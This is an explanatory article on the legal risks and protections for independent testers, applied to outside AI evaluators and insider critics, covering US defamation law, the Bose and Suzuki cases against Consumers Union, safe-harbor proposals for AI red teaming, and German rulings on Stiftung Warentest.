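# Legal protection for independent testers and what it offers outside AI evaluators and insider critics

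## What can a company do to someone who publishes a bad test result?

Independent testers examine products they neither make nor sell. Consumer organizations crash-test cars, journalists review software, and security researchers look for flaws in phones and networks. Some of the people who know most about a product's faults work for its maker, and they sometimes report or publish what they know. A bad result can drive away customers and investors, and companies have responded by suing or threatening testers, cutting off their access, and firing employees. Over several decades, courts, legislatures and some companies have given these people partial protection, usually one group at a time.

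With artificial intelligence, the people who may publish bad results now include third-party evaluators and insider critics. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI company that tests its models (the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or reviews its safety claims, with or without the company's consent. An insider critic is a current or former employee or contractor who reports or publishes concerns about the company's products or conduct.

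Most leading AI models run on their developers' computers, and testers reach them through accounts that the developer can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that this gives developers more control over research than earlier technology companies had. They noted that search engines require no account and anyone can read the posts on many social media platforms, but nobody outside the company sees what a chatbot tells other users. Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an exception, because researchers can run them on their own computers. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still listed developers' control over access, and researchers' risk of losing it, among the obstacles to outside scrutiny.

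### Four kinds of tester

An uninvited outside tester opens an ordinary account and starts asking questions. Much of this work is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully to find its flaws. These testers don't need anyone's approval, so there can be a great many of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) credits outside evaluation with a scale and diversity that company teams cannot match, and with freedom from "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. The report slightly overstates that freedom, since opening an account normally means accepting the company's terms. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), which deals with health chatbots, says that terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restrict large-scale testing through the consumer website. Researchers can instead use an API, which lets one program send requests to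 another, but they may then miss behavior that depends on the website's own safety layers or on what the chatbot remembers about a user.

An admitted evaluator works with the company's agreement, and sometimes for a fee. The usual example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Such an evaluator sees much that no customer sees, but accepts restrictions in return. One evaluation group explains in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing.

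Reviewers and journalists write about products they have bought or borrowed, or report on tests that other people ran. Reporting on someone else's test still carries legal risk, because a person who repeats a false accusation is usually as liable for it as the person who first made it.

Insider critics often have the best evidence, including test results the company chose not to publish. They also have the most to lose, since the company pays their salary and has usually had them sign a confidentiality agreement. The categories of insider and outsider overlap, because an engineer who leaves an AI company to join a testing nonprofit becomes an outsider, but her promises to her old employer may still bind her.

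### Claims that a company must take to court

The most familiar claim is defamation (libel if written, slander if spoken), which companies can bring as well as people. According to *Defamation*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, a plaintiff in the United States typically has to prove that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement about them to someone else, without a legal privilege, and was at least negligent in doing so. The plaintiff must also prove that the statement caused harm, unless it is a type for which the law requires no such proof. Truth is a complete defense, and Justia's *Defamation Law* adds that a statement of opinion cannot support a claim. Some plaintiffs must also prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

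Product disparagement is a false statement about a company's goods, rather than its name, that costs the seller money. Lawyers also call it trade libel, or malicious falsehood in England. The requirements are stricter than for defamation. According to the legal-education site LawShelf, the plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally made a false disparaging statement, published it to others and caused actual economic loss by doing so. A general complaint about lost goodwill is not enough. Plaintiffs often bring several claims over the same publication. In one New York case, the plaintiffs sued over a broadcast about the ice-cream brand D'Lites, claiming both disparagement of goods and interference with their business relations.

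A tester who promises not to publish something and then publishes it may owe the company compensation for breach of contract, even if the report is accurate. For an outside tester, the contract is usually the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues explain that violating the usage policy, which lists what users may not do with the models, also violates the terms. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and admitted evaluators sign access agreements. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something. To defend against a contract claim, the tester has to argue that the promise does not cover the publication or that a court should refuse to enforce it.

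Anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws concern how the tester got the result. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute in the United States, allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumvention, or getting past a technical lock on a copyrighted work, even if nobody copies anything. Longpre and colleagues warned that AI developers could try to use both laws against researchers, though they conceded that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated. They noted that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged in its defense that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Both statutes also carry criminal penalties for some violations, which only a prosecutor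 can seek.

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue a person who acquires it by improper means, such as theft, or who discloses it in breach of a duty of confidence. Such a claim is weak against an outsider who types questions into a public chatbot and reads the answers, as any customer could, but much stronger against an employee who gives internal test results to a newspaper.

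### What a company can do alone

A company can close a tester's account without going to court. AI companies have done this to researchers in the middle of their work, and the terms of service commonly reserve the right to do so. *Testing the Black Box* adds that a platform can, on its own, block a tester's internet address or send a cease-and-desist letter, in which a lawyer demands that the recipient stop. A company can also refuse a reviewer early copies of its next product, or decline to work with an evaluator again.

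The possibility of losing access can influence an evaluator even if no company makes a threat. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents in use inside four companies, METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. For instance, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It still stood by its conclusions.

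An employer can dismiss a worker, and in most of the United States it may do so for any reason that no law or contract forbids. It can also withhold severance pay or shares, a threat that OpenAI's exit agreements contained until 2024.

When the company acts without going to court, such as by closing a researcher's account, the researcher has to start any lawsuit. That means finding a lawyer and identifying a legal right that the company violated. There may be no such right if the terms let the company close accounts without a reason.

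A company can also use a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony backed by a court's power to punish refusal. In an American federal civil case, a party's lawyer can issue one to someone outside the case without asking a judge first, and the recipient then has to comply or pay to object. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas connected with the company's litigation against Elon Musk. One went to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had worked on SB 53, a California AI transparency bill. In an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy served him at home at dinnertime, and that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill.

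The nonprofits called this intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that it had not brought a separate suit against Encode or Calvin and that service by a sheriff is standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called The Midas Project, said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news coverage of the demands, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. These groups criticized OpenAI's policies and structure and did not test its models, but a tester with relevant documents could receive the same demand.

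| Company's response | Uninvited outsider | Admitted evaluator | Reviewer or journalist | Insider critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation or disparagement suit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract suit | Under the terms of service | Under the access agreement | If the reviewer accepted terms | Under confidentiality or exit agreements |
| Anti-hacking or anti-circumvention suit | If the test gets past a restriction | If the test exceeds the agreed scope | If the reviewer also tests | If the employee takes files without authorization |
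| Trade-secret suit | Rarely | Yes | Possibly, over leaked material | Yes |
| Loss of account or access | Yes | Yes | Yes, including early copies | Yes |
| Dismissal or withheld pay | No | Loss of a fee or future work | Not by the company tested | Yes |
| Subpoenas and legal costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What a protection can do

Legal protections take effect at different stages. Some defeat a claim on its merits. A tester whose statement was true should win a defamation case, though perhaps only after years of litigation and a legal bill larger than the organization's budget. Anti-SLAPP laws address that cost by letting a defendant sued over speech on a public matter seek early dismissal, often with legal costs paid.

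Other rules prevent the claim from arising. A research exemption takes defined research out of a legal prohibition. A legal safe harbor is a promise or rule that researchers who keep to stated conditions will not face a lawsuit or prosecution. Longpre and colleagues drafted such a promise for AI companies, in which the company states that it considers research within the rules "authorized" under the CFAA and waives any conflicting terms of use. The CFAA is aimed at unauthorized access, so a company that has given permission has little basis to sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers could make such commitments now, before any legislature acts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing the safe harbor for admitted evaluators into the evaluation agreement, so that it covers testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed process. A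 company's promise cannot stop a prosecutor, however, and it does not bind anyone else who might sue.

Finally, the law can compensate someone after the harm. An anti-retaliation law forbids employers from punishing workers for making protected reports, and a worker who wins a case under such a law may recover lost pay or the job itself. This helps less if the case takes years and the worker needs the income sooner.

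None of the courtroom defenses restores a closed account, so Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate technical safe harbor, a promise by the company not to suspend or close the accounts of researchers who keep to stated conditions. They reviewed the policies of seven AI developers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief on that review, reported that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

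### An invented example

In an invented case, a nonprofit with a staff of three opens an ordinary account with an AI company and sends its chatbot 2,000 prompts. The staff read the answers, judge 240 (12%) unsafe, and publish the result. The company replies that the true rate is 3%, closes the nonprofit's account, and threatens to sue.

At a rate of 3%, the nonprofit should have found about 60 unsafe answers, and chance alone would almost never produce 240. More likely the two sides measured different things. The nonprofit may have picked harder prompts than ordinary users write, or used a stricter definition of unsafe. The company's figure may also be wrong. The wording of the publication therefore matters a good deal, because "We judged 240 of 2,000 answers unsafe" describes the nonprofit's own test, while "this chatbot gives unsafe answers 12% of the time" is a claim about everyone's use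 of the product. The nonprofit cannot rerun the prompts to check because its account is closed.

Then an employee of the company tells a reporter that internal tests matched the nonprofit's result. If that is true, the company's own tests support the 12% figure, and the company may have known this when it announced 3%. But the nonprofit does not have those tests, and the employee can be fired for talking about them. The reporter has to decide whether to print a claim that only the company's records could confirm.

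## When can a manufacturer win a defamation case over a test in the United States?

If the company in the invented example sued the nonprofit for defamation in an American court, it would normally have to prove that the report was false, whereas in England the defendant has to prove that it was true. Minor errors don't make a report false if the substance is right, so a report of 240 unsafe answers would still be treated as true if the correct count was 236.

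Most test reports make claims about a product, such as "This car tips over in sharp turns," and the maker would sue over such a claim for product disparagement. A report that accuses the company of dishonesty, such as "The maker knew the car tipped over and hid it," can support an ordinary defamation claim. It can be hard to show that a test report reduced sales, because prices, competitors and other bad news also affect sales.

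In the best-known cases over published tests, however, the parties fought mainly about what the tester knew or suspected at the time of publication.

### The actual malice rule

The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by civil rights supporters that got several facts wrong about events in Montgomery, Alabama, including what the police had done. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued, and a local jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that the First Amendment prevents a public official from recovering damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The justices reasoned that people who debate public affairs will make mistakes, and that critics who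 feared having to prove every fact in court would keep quiet even when they were right. The Court later extended the rule to public figures who hold no office.

The plaintiff must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". Carelessness isn't enough. *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes two ways to prove recklessness. The plaintiff can show directly that the publisher was highly aware that the statement was probably false. The plaintiff can also show that the publisher had obvious reasons to doubt the statement and did not act reasonably to resolve those doubts, so that a jury could infer that the publisher was avoiding the truth on purpose. Failing to investigate, disliking the company or wanting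 to sell magazines does not prove malice by itself, though a jury may weigh the publisher's motives with the other evidence.

Courts often treat large manufacturers as public figures. The usual reasoning is that public figures have generally exposed themselves to public scrutiny and have the means to answer false statements (Tannenbaum, 2003, *'Actual malice' and product disparagement*). A carmaker that advertises nationally fits this description, and so do OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A startup that sells a diagnostic model to a few hospitals may not. If a court treated it as a private plaintiff, the startup might win by showing only that the tester was negligent. The tester could not make the startup a public figure by attacking it, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create their own defense that way. An evaluator who tests small vendors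 may therefore have less protection than one who tests the largest developers.

A tester does not need to work for a newspaper to have First Amendment protection in a defamation case. In *Obsidian Finance Group v. Cox* (2014), the Ninth Circuit gave a blogger the same protection as the institutional press.

Several plaintiffs have recently asked the Supreme Court to abandon or narrow *Sullivan*. The Court declined to hear the casino developer Steve Wynn's appeal in March 2025. On June 29, 2026, it also declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who had lost a defamation case against CNN and wanted *Sullivan* overruled. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026), arguing that the Constitution provides no basis for the public-figure rule. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him. It takes four votes to hear a case, and Quinn reported in *Supreme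 Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN* that no other justice had shown interest in reconsidering the decision. President Trump was also planning an appeal that June, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump will ask Supreme Court to revive his US$475 million CNN defamation lawsuit* (2026). His suit concerned CNN's use of the phrase "Big Lie", which the lower courts had treated as opinion. The Court's refusals left *Sullivan* in force but did not endorse it, since declining a case decides nothing about its merits.

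### *Bose v. Consumers Union*

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the nonprofit Consumers Union, reviewed several medium-priced loudspeakers, including the Bose 901, an unconventional design that bounced most of its sound off the wall behind it. *The Untold Story Behind the Bose CU Case* (1984) quotes the review, which praised the sound as "spacious" but complained that a violin seemed ten feet wide and that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room".

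After Consumers Union refused Bose's request for a retraction, Bose sued for product disparagement in a federal court in Massachusetts, where a judge heard the case without a jury. He found that the sound moved back and forth along the wall between the two speakers, so the words "about the room" were false. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*, the engineer who supervised the test had written "around the room" in his report, and the magazine's editors changed the phrase. The engineer testified that he had meant movement along the wall. The judge found this impossible to believe, concluded that Consumers Union had published the sentence with actual malice, and ruled for Bose.

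In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a ruling by the federal appeals court in Boston, which had reversed the trial judge's decision. The main question was how much the appeal judges had to defer to the trial judge. Appeal judges ordinarily accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless the findings are clearly wrong, but the Court held that this rule does not govern a finding of actual malice. Appeal judges must examine the record themselves and decide whether it shows malice with "convincing clarity", although they may still give weight to the trial judge's view of which witnesses were telling the truth.

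The justices then agreed with the appeals court that Bose had not proved malice. The engineer may have given a poor explanation years later, but that did not show he knew the phrase was wrong when the magazine printed it. A court that disbelieves a witness still needs other evidence to conclude that the opposite of his testimony is true. The Supreme Court found that the difference between sound moving around a room and sound wandering back and forth was small enough to fall within the "breathing space" that free speech requires.

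The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires actual malice in every product disparagement suit. The trial judge had applied the requirement, Bose did not contest it on appeal, and the justices assumed that it applied. Tannenbaum found that most courts facing the question had adopted the requirement or made the same assumption. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that often supports businesses in court, has argued that negligence should be enough because disparagement concerns money, not reputation.

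Even if the Foundation's argument succeeded, a careless tester would not automatically lose. Regardless of what the Constitution requires, many states make a disparagement plaintiff show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But state law is easier to change than a constitutional rule, so testers cannot treat *Bose* as a permanent guarantee.

### *Suzuki v. Consumers Union*

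Suzuki made a more serious accusation against Consumers Union, claiming that its testers had set out to make the Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, tip over in a 1988 test. News stories had already described the vehicle as unstable, and a Samurai had rolled onto its side at 15 mph while a Consumers Union employee was driving it on a snow-covered gravel road.

On April 20, 1988, two of the organization's drivers took the Samurai through its standard course, which simulated a sudden swerve around an obstacle. They made 37 runs without the car tipping up, and both rated it at least as highly as the others they drove that day. Ron Denison, a former employee, later testified that the magazine's editorial director told one of the drivers, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." David Pittle, the technical director, who was not a test driver, then drove the car. On his tenth run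 two wheels left the ground, and an onlooker shouted "yeah!" The court record does not show whether Pittle had planned to make ten runs or stopped because the car had tipped.

Consumers Union then changed the course to reproduce what had happened to Pittle. It moved the obstacle three feet to the left and gave drivers 50 feet instead of 60 to steer around it. On April 26 one driver tipped the Samurai onto its safety outriggers on his fifteenth run, and another did so on his second. The testers' videotape includes some satisfied remarks, such as "That's it. That looked pretty good." The Samurai tipped twice more in May. None of the other vehicles tipped on the new course, although an Isuzu Trooper hit cones in three of its four runs. In July *Consumer Reports* rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable" under the headline "Warning: The Suzuki rolls over too easily".

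Suzuki sued in April 1996, after the magazine's anniversary issue repeated the finding. In May 2000 the trial judge ruled for Consumers Union without a trial, holding that no reasonable jury could find clear and convincing evidence of malice. A Ninth Circuit panel reversed the ruling 2–1 in June 2002. Judge Wallace Tashima wrote that a jury could infer rigging from the repeated runs, the timing of the course change and the employees' reactions. He wrote that it could also consider a financial motive, because Consumers Union had taken on debt for a new headquarters and later used the Samurai story in its fundraising.

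The panel did not find that anyone had rigged the test. At that stage the judges had to assume that a jury would believe Suzuki's witnesses and draw reasonable conclusions in Suzuki's favor. Tashima acknowledged that the evidence of careful reporting might carry more weight at trial.

Tashima gave a separate reason for sending the case to a jury. In September 1988 the federal highway safety agency had criticized the test because its results depended on the driver, and had written that "probably any light utility vehicle could be made to roll over" in this way. Consumers Union published a detailed reply, which Tashima found mostly satisfactory, but it did not address the drivers' influence on the results. He held that a jury could treat this omission as purposeful avoidance of the truth.

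Judge Susan Graber, whose vote was needed for the majority, took a narrower view. She thought only two statements, both short summaries from 1996, should go to a jury. One, in the anniversary issue, was that tests had shown that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns", but a jury might find that the drivers had to coax it into rolling over. The other, in a background paper, was that Consumers Union created the new course "because" it had discovered that the Samurai tended to roll over. She thought a jury could find that the organization had designed the course to produce that tendency.

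Consumers Union asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and on May 19, 2003, the court declined. The vote was 13 to 11, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court denies review of Suzuki v. Consumers Union* (2003). Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the eleven judges who wanted a rehearing, called the decision "the death of consumer ratings". He pointed out that the 1988 article had told readers the Samurai did well on the standard course and the testers then made the course harder. He compared this to a laboratory that hears of fires in one brand of clothes dryer and tries more flammable loads. The laboratory has not cheated if it tells readers what it did and the other dryers do not catch fire.

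Kozinski was right that a tester may redesign an experiment to look for a suspected fault. But the passages he quoted from the article give speeds and the distances between cones, not the number of runs on the harder course. A reader could not tell from them that the first driver had completed 14 runs on that course before the car tipped.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2003, and the parties settled on July 8, 2004. The Reporters Committee's *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004) reported that neither side paid the other or admitted fault. Suzuki and Consumers Union agreed in a joint statement that Consumers Union had never meant to imply that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving. Consumers Union told its readers that it stood by the test and had retracted nothing. Its lawyer put the cost of defending the Samurai review at $5 million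 to $6 million in Tannenbaum's *Suzuki case exposes vulnerability of reviews* (2003). The settlement left the Ninth Circuit's opinion in place, and federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, still have to follow it.

Isuzu sued Consumers Union over a similar test of its Trooper, and the case went to trial. In April 2000 a Los Angeles jury found that some of the statements about the Trooper were false. It also found that Consumers Union had made one of them with reckless disregard for the truth, but it awarded Isuzu no damages.

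### Opinions and scientific disputes

A tester can also argue that the disputed statement is an opinion, which nobody can prove false. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), an Ohio newspaper columnist had implied that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath. The Supreme Court refused to protect a statement just because its author presents it as opinion. "In my opinion, the company faked its safety results" still implies that the writer knows facts that show the company did so. But calling a chatbot's tone annoying makes no claim that a court could test.

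Many test conclusions fall between these examples. "Not acceptable" and "unsafe" are judgments, but readers assume that measurements support them. Courts often protect such a judgment when the author accurately sets out the facts behind it, because readers can decide for themselves whether the conclusion follows. But the Court warned in *Milkovich* that an opinion based on incorrect or incomplete facts can still imply something false.

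Consumers Union won a case this way in 2002. *Consumer Reports* had written that Lights of America's compact fluorescent bulbs "consistently fell short of their rated life" and had recommended other brands. A California appeals court held that Consumers Union was not liable because it had described its testing procedure and made no false statements. Lights of America could disagree with the recommendation but could not show that the magazine had misled readers about the test.

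Courts have been even more reluctant to settle disagreements among scientists. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies sued over a journal article that associated its product with more deaths than a competitor's. The competitor had paid for the research, and ONY claimed that the authors had left out data that would have changed the comparison. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal. It treated conclusions on a disputed scientific question much like opinions, as long as the authors accurately described their data and methods and did not use fraudulent data. Other researchers could examine the analysis and publish criticisms.

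The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, reached a similar result in *Pacira BioSciences v. American Society of Anesthesiologists* (2023). Pacira sued for trade libel after the society's journal published articles concluding that its painkiller worked no better than cheaper alternatives. The judges treated these conclusions as opinions that could not support the claim. They noted that the authors had disclosed their methods and that the journal's specialist readers could assess them.

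An AI evaluator who publishes prompts, scoring rules and results can make much the same argument, especially since researchers disagree about how to measure a model's safety. But *ONY* and *Pacira* both involved peer-reviewed medical journals. Many AI evaluations appear first on a company or nonprofit website, and the public may see only a score or a chart. A court could decide that those readers are less able to judge the method. A court would also have no reason to protect invented results or a false account of how the researchers got them.

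### Tests of AI models

Red teamers deliberately do much of what Suzuki complained about. They change a prompt when the model refuses it, keep trying, and are pleased when something works. None of this is malicious if the report claims only what the search found. "We found a prompt that made the model give instructions for a dangerous chemical" can be true after one success in a thousand attempts. But "The model readily gives such instructions" is a claim about frequency, so readers need the number of attempts to judge it.

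Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others. A tester who makes 300 attempts then has about a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer, compared with about 18% for 20 attempts. A tester who made 300 attempts on one company's model and 20 on another's could easily report that only the first had failed, even though the two were equally safe. If the tester knew about the difference in effort and left it out of the report, the first company would have some evidence of malice.

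The nonprofit in the invented example reported 240 unsafe answers to 2,000 prompts. If its staff had actually sent 10,000 prompts and discarded 8,000 that got safe answers, the true rate would be 2.4%, close to the company's figure of 3%. The published numbers would accurately describe the remaining prompts, but readers would wrongly assume they covered the whole test. A staff message suggesting that they "drop the boring ones" would help the company prove that the omission was deliberate.

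The staff could have used the same 8,000 prompts honestly, as a pilot to learn which kinds of request caused trouble. They could then have written 2,000 new prompts of those kinds and reported both stages. The second stage might still have produced a 12% failure rate, but readers would have known that it applied to deliberately difficult prompts. This would resemble Consumers Union's harder course, with the number of runs also reported.

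| Evidence in *Suzuki* | Equivalent in an AI test | Record or disclosure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 37 runs without a tip-up | Prompts that produced safe answers | The number of attempts alongside the number of failures |
| Driving until the car tipped | Prompting until the model failed | A stopping rule, written before testing began |
| A harder course after the car passed | New prompts after the model refused | Results from both sets, with the reason for the change |
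| Remarks welcoming a tip-up | Staff messages hoping for a failure | Scoring by people who do not know which model gave the answer |
| No answer to criticism about drivers | No answer to criticism that experts wrote the prompts | A published reply, or another test with ordinary users' prompts |
| "Easily rolls over in turns" | "Easily jailbroken" in a headline | A summary that states the test conditions |

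Records made at the time are more persuasive than later testimony. Consumers Union's employees said that they believed their report, but the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could disbelieve them. A dated protocol calling for ten runs by Pittle would have shown that he had planned to stop after the tenth. For an AI test, useful records include the full prompts and answers, the exact model version, the settings, and a log of every run the team excluded and why. The company's lawyers can demand these files, including any embarrassing messages. Deleting them after a threat of legal action would probably be much worse than handing them over, since a court can punish the destruction of evidence.

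Scoring needs the same care. Many evaluators use one AI model to grade another's answers, because people cannot read them all. If a team checks 100 grades by hand and finds 30 wrong, it has an obvious reason to doubt the total score. It could still publish if it corrects the scores or reports the error rate, but publishing the original total without mentioning the errors would give the company evidence of recklessness.

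Before publishing, a tester can send the results to the company and ask what is wrong with them. A bare denial adds little to the company's case, because courts do not expect publishers to abandon a story whenever its subject denies it. A specific objection matters more. If the company shows, for example, that the nonprofit's scoring rule counted polite refusals as unsafe answers, the staff should check the rule and publish what they find. If they ignore the objection, they would be in roughly the position Consumers Union was in over its drivers' influence.

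Courts assess malice at the moment of publication, so an objection that arrives later does not make the original report malicious, though it can help show malice in a later one. The 1996 statements exposed Consumers Union partly because they followed eight years of criticism. AI companies update their models far more often than carmakers redesign cars, and a tester who repeats a March result in October as if it described the current version may know that the model has changed. Including the version and date in every summary would largely avoid this problem.

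Because its account is closed, the nonprofit in the invented example can answer an objection only by rechecking the saved answers and telling readers that it could not repeat the test. A company that shut off a tester's access would have trouble persuading a court that the tester avoided the truth by not repeating the test.

Insider critics and admitted evaluators have to consider the other results they have seen. An outsider who finds a 12% failure rate may know of no better figure. An engineer who has read five internal studies, four of which found a rate near 3%, cannot safely describe the fifth as the company's result without mentioning the others. Having read the studies can also protect her if they support what she says. A reporter she speaks to should ask to see them, because the Supreme Court has cited a story based entirely on an unverified anonymous telephone call as an example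 of recklessness.

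## How are testers and reviewers protected outside the United States?

In *Suzuki*, the American judges argued mostly about what Consumers Union's staff had believed when they published. A German court would have started with the driving test, asking whether the testers were neutral, competent and even-handed. English courts also look closely at how a publisher checked its facts, and English law has a special defense for peer-reviewed research. These rules favor careful testers, but they are harder than American law on someone who makes a careless mistake about a large company, because in the United States the company would usually have to prove actual malice.

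### Germany's rule for product tests

The leading German case concerned ski bindings. Stiftung Warentest, a consumer-testing foundation that the West German state set up in 1964, compared safety bindings in the November 1969 issue of its magazine, *test*. A leading manufacturer sued to stop it from distributing the report. The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, recounts the case in its guide for companies, *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*. The manufacturer complained that there were no settled scientific criteria for judging bindings, that the foundation had worked with limited means and departed from its original plan, and that its product selection was unrepresentative.

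The manufacturer lost in the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, on December 9, 1975 (VI ZR 157/73). The court weighed a company's right to carry on its business against the tester's freedom of expression. It held that a comparative test is generally lawful if the testers are neutral, have the necessary expertise and make a genuine effort to reach correct results. Their methods and conclusions must be defensible, meaning that informed people could reasonably argue for them, but the results do not have to be correct. Within those limits, the tester decides what to test and how to grade it. Deliberate misjudgments and a deliberately one-sided choice of products are not protected, but a manufacturer cannot complain just because the tester was too kind to a competitor or left out an even worse product.

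In 1987 the same court ruled against a compost shredder manufacturer whose product had received a lower overall grade because it failed on safety. The court held that testers may set stricter requirements than the industry's own technical standards. By 2011 BDI was advising its members that suing the foundation made sense only in exceptional cases.

A more recent case, LG München I's *Voraussetzungen eines zulässigen vergleichenden Warentests* (2023), shows what judges examine. A Munich trial court considered a 30 km/h crash test in which a bicycle carrier came off the tow bar and flew away. The foundation had given the carrier a failing grade, *mangelhaft* ("deficient"). The maker objected that the test sled had no replica of a car's rear end. It said the industry standard made the replica optional at up to 16 km/h but compulsory at about twice that speed. The judges found no such requirement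 in the standard. They added that the standard set only minimum requirements and that a 30 km/h crash was quite possible in city traffic. The sled had also braked harder than planned, at 13 g instead of about 10 g, but the other carriers had been tested under similar braking.

The court gave considerable weight to the foundation's dealings with manufacturers before the test. The foundation had sent them its plan, discussed it with them at a meeting and then sent a revised version, and this maker had not objected to the method. The foundation's records were weaker. They listed a clamping force lower than the one in the maker's instructions. A technician explained that he had measured the force when the carrier clicked into place and had then tightened it further. The judges believed him, although he had not brought his handwritten note of the final figure to court.

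### Ritter Sport and the hazelnut chocolate

German courts treat most of a test report as opinion, including measurements that merely support a grade. But if readers would take a factual statement as information in its own right, the court asks whether it is true. A publisher who should have known such a statement was false may have to pay damages, although the law exempts some publishers who did not know and had a legitimate interest in the subject.

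Stiftung Warentest lost a case over a factual statement of this kind. In late November 2013, it gave Ritter Sport's whole-hazelnut chocolate a failing grade. The grade reflected the label, not the quality of the chocolate (Hildenbrand and Kühl 2014, *Ritter Sport und Stiftung Warentest*). The label listed a natural flavoring, but the foundation said the flavoring, piperonal, was chemically produced. Ritter Sport insisted that it used only piperonal from natural sources.

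On November 28 a Munich court ordered the foundation to stop making that claim, according to Clifford Chance (2014), the law firm that represented the flavoring's supplier, Symrise. The same court confirmed the order in January 2014. Ritter Sport's lawyers, Gleiss Lutz, reported that the judges acknowledged the foundation's broad discretion but found that the facts did not justify its statements. The Munich appeal court agreed in September, and no further appeal was possible.

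Finding piperonal in a chocolate bar does not by itself show how the supplier made it. The foundation had argued that piperonal could only be obtained with chemicals, according to ConfectioneryNews' *German appeal court rejects ‘natural’ vanilla suit against Ritter* (2014), so it was inferring the production method from a general belief about the flavoring. The foundation would have been safer reporting the piperonal and saying that it knew of no natural way to make it in commercial quantities. The courts were deciding on a preliminary injunction, so they never held a full trial on how Symrise produced the flavoring.

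Until recently, these defeats brought the foundation little more than legal fees and embarrassment. BDI noted in 2011 that no final judgment had ever ordered the foundation to pay damages. In 2026, however, the Frankfurt appeal court held it liable in principle for a flawed smoke-detector test, as Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026) reported. The foundation had rated a Pyrexx detector "poor" in 2020 and withdrew the rating years later because the test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage. The court held the foundation liable only for its own errors, not for those of outside laboratories.

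MTR Legal's *Frankfurt Higher Regional Court*, a law firm's summary of what appears to be the same decision, describes the required test procedure as "methodically comprehensible, appropriate, and error-free". If German courts took "error-free" literally, they would abandon much of the 1975 ruling, which required only a genuine effort to be right. The exclusion for outside laboratories suggests a narrower reading, in which testers are liable only for their own unsound choices.

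### An AI evaluation in a German court

The nonprofit in the invented example could rely on the German rule even if it published only a blog post. Its small staff would not count against it, since the ski-binding manufacturer complained about the tester's limited means and lost. But a court would examine how the staff chose the prompts and checked the scores. If they compared several chatbots, it would expect equal treatment. Trying far harder to break one model than another could make the comparison unlawful in Germany even if nobody meant to mislead. Funding from a rival AI company would raise doubts about neutrality.

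The nonprofit could also copy Stiftung Warentest and show its plan to the companies first. An AI company could respond faster than a carmaker, by adding a filter that blocks the announced prompts, so it would be better to share the scoring rules and the types of question but keep the prompts secret.

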